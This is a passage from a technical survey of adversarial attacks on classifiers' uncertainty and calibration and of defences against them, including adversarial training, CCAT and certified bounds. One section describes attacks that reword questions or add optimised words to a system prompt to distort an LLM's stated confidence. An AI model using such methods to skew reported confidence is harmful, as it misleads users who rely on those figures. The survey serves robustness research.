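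Their most effective version, the stabilising attack, raises the average probability of whatever class the network already predicts:

minimise −log E[p_ŷ(x + δ)] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ŷ is the predicted class, and the average is over the random draws of a dropout network or the members of an ensemble. As all the draws move towards the same class, both the entropy and the variance fall. Moving the draws towards one class worked better than minimising the variance directly, and accuracy did not change.

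With a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the variance of a five-member ensemble to about 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for dropout networks. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found on ImageNet that ensembles were more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient still. Both results can be true because the ImageNet study measured whether errors rank above correct answers, which the size of the variance does not determine. The CIFAR-10 attack also took 150 steps and used up to six times the budget that had already disrupted the ImageNet ensemble's ranking.

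The attack also made unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100 and attacked the CIFAR-100 images. As the attack budget grew, the systems began to reject the ordinary CIFAR-10 images before the unfamiliar ones.

They also attacked deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), a distance-based method. DUQ encodes each input as a list of numbers, predicts the class with the nearest centre, and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. An attacker who moves the encoding of a cat photograph onto the "dog" centre therefore changes the label and removes the uncertainty at once. Ten steps of PGD were enough to attack both. On unfamiliar images, small changes quickly made the uncertainty unreliable, although accuracy after refusals did not fall to zero even when larger changes were allowed. Ledda and colleagues suggest that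 such images may start too far from any centre for the attack to bring them very close.

### Attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) attacked calibration instead, using four attacks that Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*. One raises all confidences and another lowers them all. A "maximum miscalibration" attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, like the attack on ImageNet classifiers above. The fourth pushes the confidence on each input towards a random value, which does less damage but looks more natural.

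A hypothetical example shows how much these attacks can differ. A two-class classifier is right on 90 of 100 inputs and gives each prediction 90% confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The attacker can set any confidence between 50% and 100% without changing a predicted label.

| Attack | New confidences | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Raise all | 100% for every input | 0.10 |
| Random | Spread evenly from 50% to 100% | 0.17 |
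| Lower all | 50% for every input | 0.40 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50% if correct, 100% if wrong | 0.55 |

An accurate classifier has little room to become overconfident on average, so lowering its confidence distorts ECE more than raising it does. Raising confidence is the greater safety risk, however, because it lets errors through, while lowering it leads to needless checks. ECE alone therefore does not show how dangerous an attack is.

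Obadinma and colleagues also proposed two defences. One trains the classifier on examples from the maximum miscalibration attack, and the other moves low confidence scores into a higher range after training.

### Do adversarially trained networks resist?

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues asked whether ordinary adversarial training, which targets only label attacks, might already be enough. Their argument considers an input with two possible classes, where the true probability of "cat" is z. Standard training leads the network to output z. In adversarial training, the attacker can lower the probability of the correct class by some amount β, so the loss becomes

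−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β)

where α is the network's output for "cat" on the unaltered input. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 90% and β is 20 points, the best output is 74%. The network becomes underconfident, which raises its entropy.

Ledda and colleagues argue from this that such networks resist both attacks that raise their uncertainty and attacks that lower it. With two classes, entropy is highest where the label changes, so a network whose labels are hard to flip is also hard to make fully uncertain. An attacker trying to lower the uncertainty has to start from a higher entropy and remove more of it.

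The second part is weaker. In the same example, the attacker can also raise the probability of "cat" by 20 points, from 74% to 94%, which is above the true 90%. A low starting confidence prevents overconfidence only if training also makes β small. The first part weakens with more classes. An output of 19% for "cat" and 9% for each of nine other classes has 98% of the maximum entropy, although the label has not changed. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

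The experiment used 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. It ran 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 images per dataset, once to lower the entropy and once to raise it. The uncertainty span is the difference between the two results. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Average spans ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, out of a maximum of 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, out of a maximum of 6.91. One CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark it as unreliable because its design is known to mask gradients.

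The table describes four of the CIFAR-10 networks. The last three columns give a signed calibration error, which is positive when the network is underconfident.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Average span | No attack | Uncertainty lowered | Uncertainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest reliable span | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Highest robust accuracy | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
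| Lowest robust accuracy | 49.3% | 0.82 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Largest span | 63.9% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Before any attack, the network with the smallest reliable span has confidence 39 points below its accuracy. Its uncertainty is always high, which partly explains why it is hard to change but also makes it not very informative. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks remained underconfident on average even after the attack that raised their confidence.

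The classification tests include no undefended network, so they do not show how much adversarial training helped. The only direct comparison comes from segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. The average span, out of a maximum of 3.04, was 2.64 for an undefended network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one. The two networks also had different architectures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

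The attacks degraded detection of unfamiliar images more. Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten new classes and attacked only the new ones. At 8/255, AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of the six networks tested, and from 0.84 to 0.35, well below chance, for the sixth.

Galil and El-Yaniv, by contrast, found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. Such training seems to limit how far an attacker can shift a model's confidence. But many predictions start with similar confidence, so a limited shift can still rank errors above correct answers and disrupt the order that a refusal rule depends on.

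### Confidence stated in words

Language models can include a confidence figure in their answers, for example "B, 80%". Users of commercial models often rely on these figures because they cannot see the underlying probabilities. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower the stated confidence by rewording multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

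Their attacks delete each word in turn to see how much the stated confidence changes, then replace the most influential words with synonyms or misspellings. They compared four prompts, including one that simply asks for an answer and a confidence percentage. Another, the multi-step prompt, asks the model to break its reasoning into steps, rate its confidence in each, and then give an overall figure. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 under the synonym attack. "Lowered" is the share of questions on which the attack reduced the stated confidence.

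| Questions | Plain prompt: average confidence | Plain prompt: lowered | Multi-step: average confidence | Multi-step: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 94.7 → 94.4 | 3.5% | 69.5 → 62.4 | 44.5% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 94.0 → 93.7 | 3.5% | 62.5 → 53.3 | 51.0% |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 96.3 → 95.6 | 14.0% | 85.2 → 71.1 | 59.0% |

Multi-step prompting lowered the stated confidence, as a repair for overconfidence would, but it also made that confidence much easier to attack. Lower confidence is not necessarily better calibrated, because calibration depends on how often the answers are right.

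Obadinma and Zhu conclude that methods with lower average confidence are more vulnerable, but there are exceptions. On StrategyQA, Llama-3-8B's average confidence was 43% with the plain prompt and 84% with the multi-step prompt. Yet an attack using synonyms and misspellings lowered its confidence on more questions with the multi-step prompt (64.5%) than with the plain one (27.5%). Random typos affected the two prompts about equally often for this model. The extra steps may give a targeted attack more places to act.

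The rewording often changed the answers as well. On average across all the tests, the synonym attack changed 22% of the initially correct answers and 35% of the initially wrong ones. Attacks that also removed or swapped words changed 42% and 74%, respectively, but some of those edits may have altered the meaning of the question.

Another attack adds a fixed series of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question. A genetic algorithm chose words that lowered confidence on sample questions. On new questions, these words lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10.3 points on average and by 29.5 points in the worst case. Random words related to uncertainty lowered it by only 0.3 points on average. The attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by less, 1.6 points, but a version with more natural sentences lowered it by 6.7 points.

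Apparent stability can also be a defect, because confidence is not well founded if it stays about the same when the question is no longer readable. When Obadinma and Zhu removed most of the words from the questions, average confidence changed by less than 15 points, though the answers changed more and more often.

Common defences did not solve the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model saw it changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of harmless prompts, depending on the dataset and prompting method. All the attacks tried to lower confidence, so the study did not test how easily an attacker could raise it on wrong answers. Smaller tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B found average drops of 4 to 7 points. All four models are more than two years old.

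### A proved limit on unfamiliar inputs

Only a proved bound can show that a confidence score is safe from every attack within a budget. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, prove one for out-of-distribution inputs. Their system, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability that an input is of a familiar kind:

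p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) · p(in | x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(in | x))

Here p(in | x) is the discriminator's output, p(y | x, in) is the classifier's output and K is the number of classes. If the discriminator considers an input unfamiliar, the result approaches an equal share for every class. Since the classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, the confidence anywhere within the budget is at most

((K − 1)/K) · max p(in | x′) + 1/K

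With ten classes, if the discriminator provably stays below 20% for every permitted change, the confidence stays below 28%, however badly the classifier behaves.

Meinke and colleagues bound the discriminator's score using interval bound propagation. They start with the range of values each pixel can take and calculate the range for each unit, layer by layer. They calculate a unit's upper limit from the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. They train the discriminator to give ordinary images a high score and to keep the upper bound on its score low around a large collection of irrelevant images.

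The bound always holds but can be loose. Suppose one unit computes x, another computes 1 − x, and the discriminator's logit is −3 times their sum, so the logit is always −3. If x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the method gives each unit a lower limit of 0.4, even though both cannot reach it together, and so bounds the logit at −2.4. With ten classes, the guaranteed limit on confidence is 17.5%, while no attack could push it above 14.3%. In deep networks, such errors build up over many layers.

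An earlier system, GOOD, applied the same technique to the whole classifier. This restricted it to fairly shallow networks, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 91%. ProoD needs bounds only for the discriminator, so the classifier can have any architecture, and Meinke and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. Negative weights in the discriminator's last layer also prevent the system from becoming certain far from the data, a failure that Hein and colleagues had proved occurs in ReLU networks.

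A strict discriminator gives strong guarantees but makes the system less sure of some ordinary images, which harms normal detection. Developers can compensate by adding a constant to the discriminator's logit, but this weakens the guarantee. In the example above, adding 3 would raise the guaranteed limit from 17.5% to 68%.

ProoD does not protect the labels of ordinary images. Its formula scales and shifts all the classifier's probabilities equally, so the same attacks flip the label, as with temperature scaling. The bound does not limit the confidence of these errors either, because it holds only around unfamiliar inputs for which someone has computed it. Meinke and colleagues exclude attacks on ordinary inputs, partly because robustness to them usually reduces accuracy.

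### Certified calibration

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde and colleagues (2024) bound how badly calibrated a classifier can become on ordinary test inputs if an attacker changes every one within a given radius.

Such a bound starts with the confidence on each input. One way to obtain it is to add noise as in median smoothing, but to average the classifier's probabilities over the noisy copies. If the average for the predicted class is m and the noise has standard deviation σ, then for any change of ℓ2 length up to ε, the new average lies between

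Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 90% and σ = 0.25, the confidence must stay between 78% and 96% at ε = 0.125, and between 61% and 99% at ε = 0.25. The label is safe up to a radius of 0.32, where the lower limit reaches 50%.

These limits can be combined into a bound for a whole test set. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, and 90 are correct. At ε = 0.125, an attacker can at most lower the confidence of the correct ones to 78% and raise that of the wrong ones to 96%. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), then rises from 0.09 to 0.135. Emde and colleagues derive an exact formula for this kind of bound.

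ECE is harder to bound because it depends on which predictions share a bin. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.29 if the correct and wrong predictions fall in different bins, but only to 0.10 if they share one. An attacker can choose bins for thousands of inputs at once, so Emde and colleagues treat the choice as a mixed-integer optimisation problem and solve it approximately.

The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, which has to recognise noisy images and may therefore be less accurate. Estimating the average also takes many runs per input. Under a standard statistical bound, a tester who wants to be 99.9% sure of the average has to allow an error of 19 percentage points with 100 noisy copies, and 2 points with 10,000.

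### The gap between attacks and guarantees

For labels, earlier studies illustrate the gap between robustness under known attacks and guaranteed robustness. The best CIFAR-10 network tested by Ledda and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 71% at 8/255 under the strongest known attacks. The efficient detector in Tramèr's comparison had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at the same budget, even though it could refuse inputs. Part of this gap comes from differences between the two systems' networks, not from loose proofs.

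On large images, certificates guarantee little about confidence at the distances that successful attacks use. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, so changing each by 0.0005 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.19, and changing each by 0.005 moves it 1.94. Changes of 0.005 were enough for Galil and El-Yaniv to make the ResNet50's confidence worse than useless. In the example with σ = 0.25, the certificate at a distance of 1.94 allows any confidence from practically 0% to 100%. It guarantees the label of a 90% prediction only up to 0.32, about a sixth of that distance. An averaged classifier might withstand more than its certificate guarantees, but only attacking it could show how much more is plausible.

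## Training for robustness and good uncertainty together

Most of the repaired classifiers that failed under PGD had been trained only on ordinary or out-of-distribution images. Adversarial training protects the predicted labels directly, so researchers who combine it with an uncertainty method can measure what that method adds.

### The adversarial training objective

Mądry and colleagues train a network's weights w to solve

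min_w E[ max L(f(x + δ; w), y) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each training step approximates the inner maximum by running the PGD attack against the current network. It then works toward the outer minimum as ordinary training does, by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Some developers attack only half of each batch, which improves accuracy on ordinary images but usually reduces robustness somewhat.

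This objective requires high confidence in the correct class everywhere within the training budget but does not constrain the classifier outside it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that robustness therefore tends not to extend beyond that budget. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had an error rate of 1.7% at its training budget of 0.3 and 100% at 0.4, even though it could refuse uncertain inputs.

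The objective can also set contradictory targets. Suppose 30% of inputs are dogs at the point 0 and the other 70% are cats at ε. The attacker can move each input onto the other point, so the network receives both labels at both points. It does best by predicting "cat" everywhere, which is wrong for 30% of ordinary inputs.

### Targets that fade with distance

Stutz and colleagues change the output that the network should learn for an attacked image. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), treats each batch as follows:

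1. For half of the images, search within the budget for the change δ that gives a wrong class the highest confidence.
2. Compute a weight λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10.
3. Give each of the K classes a target probability of (1 − λ)/K, and add λ to the target for the correct class.
4. Train on these targets for the attacked half and on the usual labels for the other half.

With ten classes and a budget of 0.03, a change of 0.003 gives λ = 0.35, so the target is 41% for the correct class and 6.5% for each of the others. A change of 0.015, half the budget, gives λ = 0.001, so the target for every class is about 10%.

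In the example with cats and dogs, the attacked inputs now have targets of 50% for each class, so the ordinary labels determine which class the network favors. The best network gives "dog" 65% at 0 and "cat" 85% at ε, and makes no errors.

After training, the system rejects any input on which its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly. ACET, by comparison, lowered confidence around noise rather than around real images.

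CCAT isn't designed to preserve the label of an attacked image. Once the perturbation reaches half the allowed budget, the training target gives the correct class almost no lead over the other classes, so a user who ignored the model's confidence could expect little protection.

### CCAT under adaptive attack

Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT with an attack missing from the tests of earlier repairs, a version of PGD that maximises the confidence in any wrong class. The attack keeps a step only if it raises that confidence, and otherwise shrinks the step size. They ran it for 1,000 steps from the original image and again from each of ten random points. They also used six other attacks, five of them black-box, and kept the most confident error that any attack found for each image.

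The table gives error rates in percent. Under attack, the error rate covers only images for which the attacker can get some version accepted, and is the share of those images that the classifier gets wrong. The adversarial training here attacks half of each batch, as CCAT does.

| Data and training | Ordinary images, no refusal | Ordinary images, refusal | Training budget, refusal | Larger ℓ∞ budget, refusal | ℓ2 attack, refusal |
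|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 81.5 |
| MNIST, CCAT | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 3.4 | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 |
| House numbers, CCAT | 2.9 | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.6 | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 10.1 | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 |

The three budgets are 0.3, 0.4 and 3 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.06 and 2 on the other datasets.

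Against the kind of attack used in training, CCAT does better than adversarial training only on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, TRADES, a refined form of adversarial training on a much larger network, had an error rate of 43.5%, compared with 68.4% for CCAT. CCAT does better against ℓ2 attacks and on ordinary images. The figures imply that, of 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, CCAT misclassifies 101 and rejects about 37 of those, while the adversarially trained network misclassifies 166 and rejects about 14. CCAT also rejected every noise image optimised for high confidence.

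Stutz and colleagues also attacked two detectors, neither adversarially trained, that compare a network's internal features with those of its training data. On CIFAR-10, the detectors' error rates at the training budget were 94% and 99%, so the comparison alone gave almost no protection against an attacker who targeted confidence.

CCAT's figures may still be too favourable. On house numbers, its error rate rose from 23.6% under the best single run of an attack to 39.1% under all 84 runs together. The error rate for adversarial training rose less, from 52.1% to 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack, but the training also makes the confidence almost flat near the edge of the budget, which may mask the gradients. An error rate that rises this much with extra runs might also rise further with more.

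Tramèr's theorem offers a rough check on the ℓ2 result. An error rate of 52.2% at a budget of 2 implies a slow classifier with robust accuracy of at most 48% at a budget of 1. The best classifiers in his comparison reached 36% at 1.35, so CCAT's result is at least plausible.

The error rate also leaves out harmless images that the attacker makes the system refuse. On house numbers, the system refused images below about 60% confidence. If a network met its training targets, changing an image by a tenth of the attack budget would lower its confidence to 41%, so an attacker could easily flood the system's human reviewers with refused images.

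### Are robust networks less overconfident?

Ordinary adversarial training may also lower confidence, although unlike CCAT it isn't designed to. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with non-robust networks of the same architectures. The robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong predictions. Under PGD attacks, many of the non-robust networks were more confident when wrong than when right.

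Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. A network can improve on this measure by lowering all its confidences, even if they then fall below its accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the robust networks were not always better calibrated on ordinary images.

Grabinski and colleagues report average calibration errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones, but these figures are hard to interpret. A network that is right on more than 90% of images, and highly confident in nearly all of them, cannot have an average gap of 0.67 between confidence and accuracy. They define a general form of ECE with an adjustable exponent. A large exponent would let the worst-calibrated predictions dominate, which may explain the 0.67.

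Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that whether robust networks were better calibrated than ordinary ones depended on the networks compared. For three older ImageNet architectures of the ResNet type, the average ECE was 0.27 for ordinary networks and 0.09 for robust ones. In a broader set of 11 pairs, adversarial training raised the calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068.

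The choice of networks probably explains much of this reversal. Six of the 11 ordinary networks are versions of ConvNeXt, which Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident. If adversarial training lowered confidence by 10 points relative to accuracy, a network that was 12 points overconfident would become only 2 points overconfident, but one that was 9 points underconfident would become 19 points underconfident. Hesse and colleagues do not report whether their networks were overconfident or underconfident, so this explanation remains untested.

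The two comparisons also use different measures. The larger comparison combines ECE with a second error averaged over all 1,000 classes, which is why its values are so small. The increase is statistically weak, since chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. Across all 326 networks in the study, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration.

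Adversarial training does not always lower confidence. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the ECE of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 4.7% to 7.7%, almost entirely through overconfidence. By contrast, Ledda and colleagues had found that most of the robust CIFAR-10 networks they tested were underconfident. One possible cause is how closely each network fits its adversarial training images, since a close fit encourages overconfidence.

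Qin and colleagues compared inputs instead of networks. Grabinski and colleagues report that Qin's team attacked ordinary networks with the Carlini-Wagner method and found that the inputs easiest to attack were badly calibrated. Better calibration would not necessarily make those inputs harder to attack. Suppose a network gives 80% confidence to each of 100 inputs, and is right on 30 of the 50 that are easy to attack and on all 50 of the others. Lowering the confidence to 60% for the easy group and raising it to 100% for the rest would calibrate both groups, but the distance from each input to the nearest error would stay the same.

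### Adding evidence to adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, combine adversarial training with an evidential network. The network outputs a Dirichlet parameter αₖ for each class, equal to its evidence plus one, and the training works with the logarithms ηₖ = log αₖ. The objective is

L_EV(α, y) + β · D(η, η′)

The first term is an evidential loss on the ordinary image. The second measures how far an attack moves the logarithms from η to η′, and training uses an attack designed to maximize this distance.

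The logarithms ηₖ determine both the class probabilities and the total evidence. If no ηₖ moves by more than 0.1, the total evidence changes by at most 11% and each probability by a factor of at most 1.22. A prediction of 82% then cannot fall below 67%, so its label cannot change. However, training reduces only the movement that PGD finds, so it doesn't guarantee any limit on how far the ηₖ can move.

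Sournac and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. With basic data augmentation, it reached 55.4% robust accuracy and 88.2% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 51.6% and 85.1% for plain adversarial training. IKL-AT, which has no evidential outputs, had a slightly higher robust accuracy of 56.2%.

For refusal, they use AUGRC, the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all refusal rates. Lower is better, but the value depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the uncertainty. If a share e of the predictions is wrong, the lowest possible AUGRC is e²/2, which the system reaches by refusing all its errors first. Refusing inputs in random order gives e/2. Subtracting the lowest possible value from the measured AUGRC leaves the part due to poor ranking. All figures below are in percent.

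| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | Perfect ranking | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.63 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.38 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

The evidential method's AUGRC improvement over plain adversarial training therefore comes from higher accuracy. Its uncertainty ranks errors no better than the plain network's softmax confidence. Its improvement over IKL-AT, however, does come from better ranking.

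All three scores are also much closer to perfect than to random, which would be 22% to 24%. The choice of attack may explain this, because AutoAttack is designed only to change labels, not to make the errors confident. PGD+, which also lowers the uncertainty, would be a harder test. Even under AutoAttack, some errors were very confident. In one comparison, TRADES with an added technique called weight perturbation could answer only 26% of attacked images at an error rate of 5%, while a perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%.

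Sournac and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The table averages results on ordinary and attacked images, and these tests used a different form of data augmentation.

| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5% | 6.67 |
| Ordinary loss instead of the evidential loss | 69.6% | 7.88 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.5% | 8.21 |
| No alignment of attacked and ordinary outputs | 20.1% | 37.67 |
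| Plain adversarial training | 67.8% | 7.93 |

The evidential loss adds about two points of accuracy, and weight perturbation adds three. Weight perturbation alters the network's weights adversarially during training and has no direct connection with uncertainty. Without it, the method is barely more accurate than plain adversarial training and has a slightly worse AUGRC. Aiming the training attack at the evidence did not help refusal either, since an ordinary label attack gave a lower AUGRC of 6.38.

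### Calibration as a guide to robustness

Chiron and colleagues use calibration to decide how strictly to limit a network's sensitivity to its input. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving an input by a distance d never moves the list of logits by more than L·d. No attack can then change a correct label within the ℓ2 radius

R = (correct logit − largest other logit) / (√2 · L)

With logits of 4, 2 and 1 and L = 10, the radius is 0.14. Temperature scaling cannot enlarge the radius, but training under a smaller L can, although this also restricts what the network can learn.

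The method, LiST, searches for the L at which the network needs no temperature scaling. After each pass through the training data, it computes the best temperature on held-back images and divides L by it. For example, a best temperature of 1.25 means the network is overconfident, so an L of 40 falls to 32. On CIFAR-10, the search ended near 35 when started from values between 0.01 and 10.

The table compares methods on CIFAR-10, with calibration measured on ordinary images and AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

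| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ECE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Label smoothing | 93.1% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Focal loss | 93.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% |
| Training on calibration attacks | 88.8% | 8.3% | 58.1% |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% |
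| LiST, larger margin | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% |

Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. It reduced the calibration error by almost two thirds, yet AutoAttack made the network misclassify practically every image. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that repairing overconfidence does not by itself protect the labels. Obadinma and colleagues' defence, which trains the network on calibration attacks, protected labels well, but less well than plain adversarial training, and its calibration was no better.

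LiST has the lowest calibration error but is 9 to 19 points less robust than adversarial training. Its robustness comes from the limit on L, as the networks with a fixed L show. With L = 4, a network is about as accurate and robust as LiST with the larger margin, but much worse calibrated. Temperature scaling after training could probably correct the calibration of both this network and the adversarially trained one without changing any predicted labels. Chiron and colleagues deliberately tested all the other methods without this correction.

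LiST offers guarantees that adversarial training lacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (0.14), it guarantees the correct label on 34.5% of images, or 63.1% with the larger margin.

### Fine-tuning CLIP

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes for which it had no labelled training images. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks often made CLIP both wrong and more certain.

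They treat CLIP's similarity scores as Dirichlet evidence. During adversarial training, they penalize any difference between the Dirichlet distributions of an attacked image and the original. They trained on one dataset of small photographs and tested on 16 datasets, using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The averages show the effect of the penalty separately from that of adversarial training.

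| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 64.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Adversarial training | 43.8% | 28.7% | 34% |
| With a penalty on the class probabilities | 45.0% | 29.1% | 35% |
| With the Dirichlet penalty | 54.2% | 30.6% | 44% |

Adversarial training supplies almost all the robustness. The Dirichlet penalty adds less than two points of robust accuracy but recovers half of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training. The attack success rate goes up because the penalty raises ordinary accuracy more than robust accuracy. TGA-ZSR, another method for fine-tuning CLIP, reached almost the same robust accuracy, 30.5%.

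The penalty also depends on the original CLIP model's predictions being reliable. On satellite images, which differ greatly from the photographs CLIP was trained on, the penalty reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.4% to 2.3%.

Lu and colleagues also tested against AutoAttack at 2/255, and report better calibration than earlier methods and better separation of right from wrong answers. These improvements help a classifier decide when to refuse to answer, although the attack again did not target its uncertainty estimates.

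### Random attackers and underconfident examples

The evidence for the two remaining methods is weaker. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* models the attacker's choice of attack as random. It trains a Bayesian network on images altered either by a one-step attack plus random noise or by a mixture of different attacks. Under a 50-step PGD attack on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 2, accuracy was 6% for the undefended network, 14% with ordinary adversarial training, 67% with the noise version and 70% with the mixture.

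The 56-point gain over adversarial training was measured against a weak baseline. The adversarially trained network was trained only on one-step attacks, and it was only 44% accurate under one of them. Its average loss on ordinary digits was 2.82, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving all ten digits equal probability. A well-trained network might have narrowed the gap considerably.

The study also includes attacks on uncertainty. The second stage of its version of PGD+ raises the entropy, whereas Feng and colleagues lower it. Raising the entropy can push a wrong prediction back towards the correct class, and the undefended network was 53% accurate under this attack. A harder test mixed digits with pictures of clothing, then made the network more uncertain about the digits and less uncertain about the clothing. When the system kept only the half of the images it was more certain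 about, the mixture-trained network was more accurate at every attack strength than the study's other main type of defence, which tries to reconstruct the original image.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, train on images that a network still classifies correctly but with very little confidence. Their attack searches for a small change that minimises

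L(p, correct class) + λ · L(p, equal probabilities)

where p is the network's prediction. With λ = 5 and ten classes, the minimum is at 25% for the correct class and 8.3% for each of the others. In one example, the confidence in a correctly identified Samoyed dog fell from 40.1% to 2.3%. Cheng and colleagues add such images to ordinary adversarial training and test the result on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with their own attack. The draft leaves both tables that compare the training methods blank, so it is weak evidence for a gain in either robustness or calibration.

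### How the tests differ

The table compares each combined method with adversarial training in its own study. The figures for Stutz and colleagues count errors only among accepted images, while the others count all images. Budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm unless otherwise noted. The last column covers attacks in the main tests that target confidence or uncertainty.

| Study | Data | Label attack and budget | Accuracy under attack: adversarial training | Accuracy under attack: combined method | Confidence attack |
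|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Seven attacks, 0.03 | 37.3% | 31.6% | Raises confidence in a wrong class |
| Sournac and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 51.6% | 55.4% | None |
| Chiron and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 61.9% | 43.3% or 53.0% | None |
| Lu and colleagues | 16 datasets | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 28.7% | 30.6% | None |
| *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* | MNIST | PGD, ℓ2 2 | 14% | 70% | Raises or lowers entropy |
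| Cheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.02 to 0.1 | – | – | Lowers confidence in the correct class |
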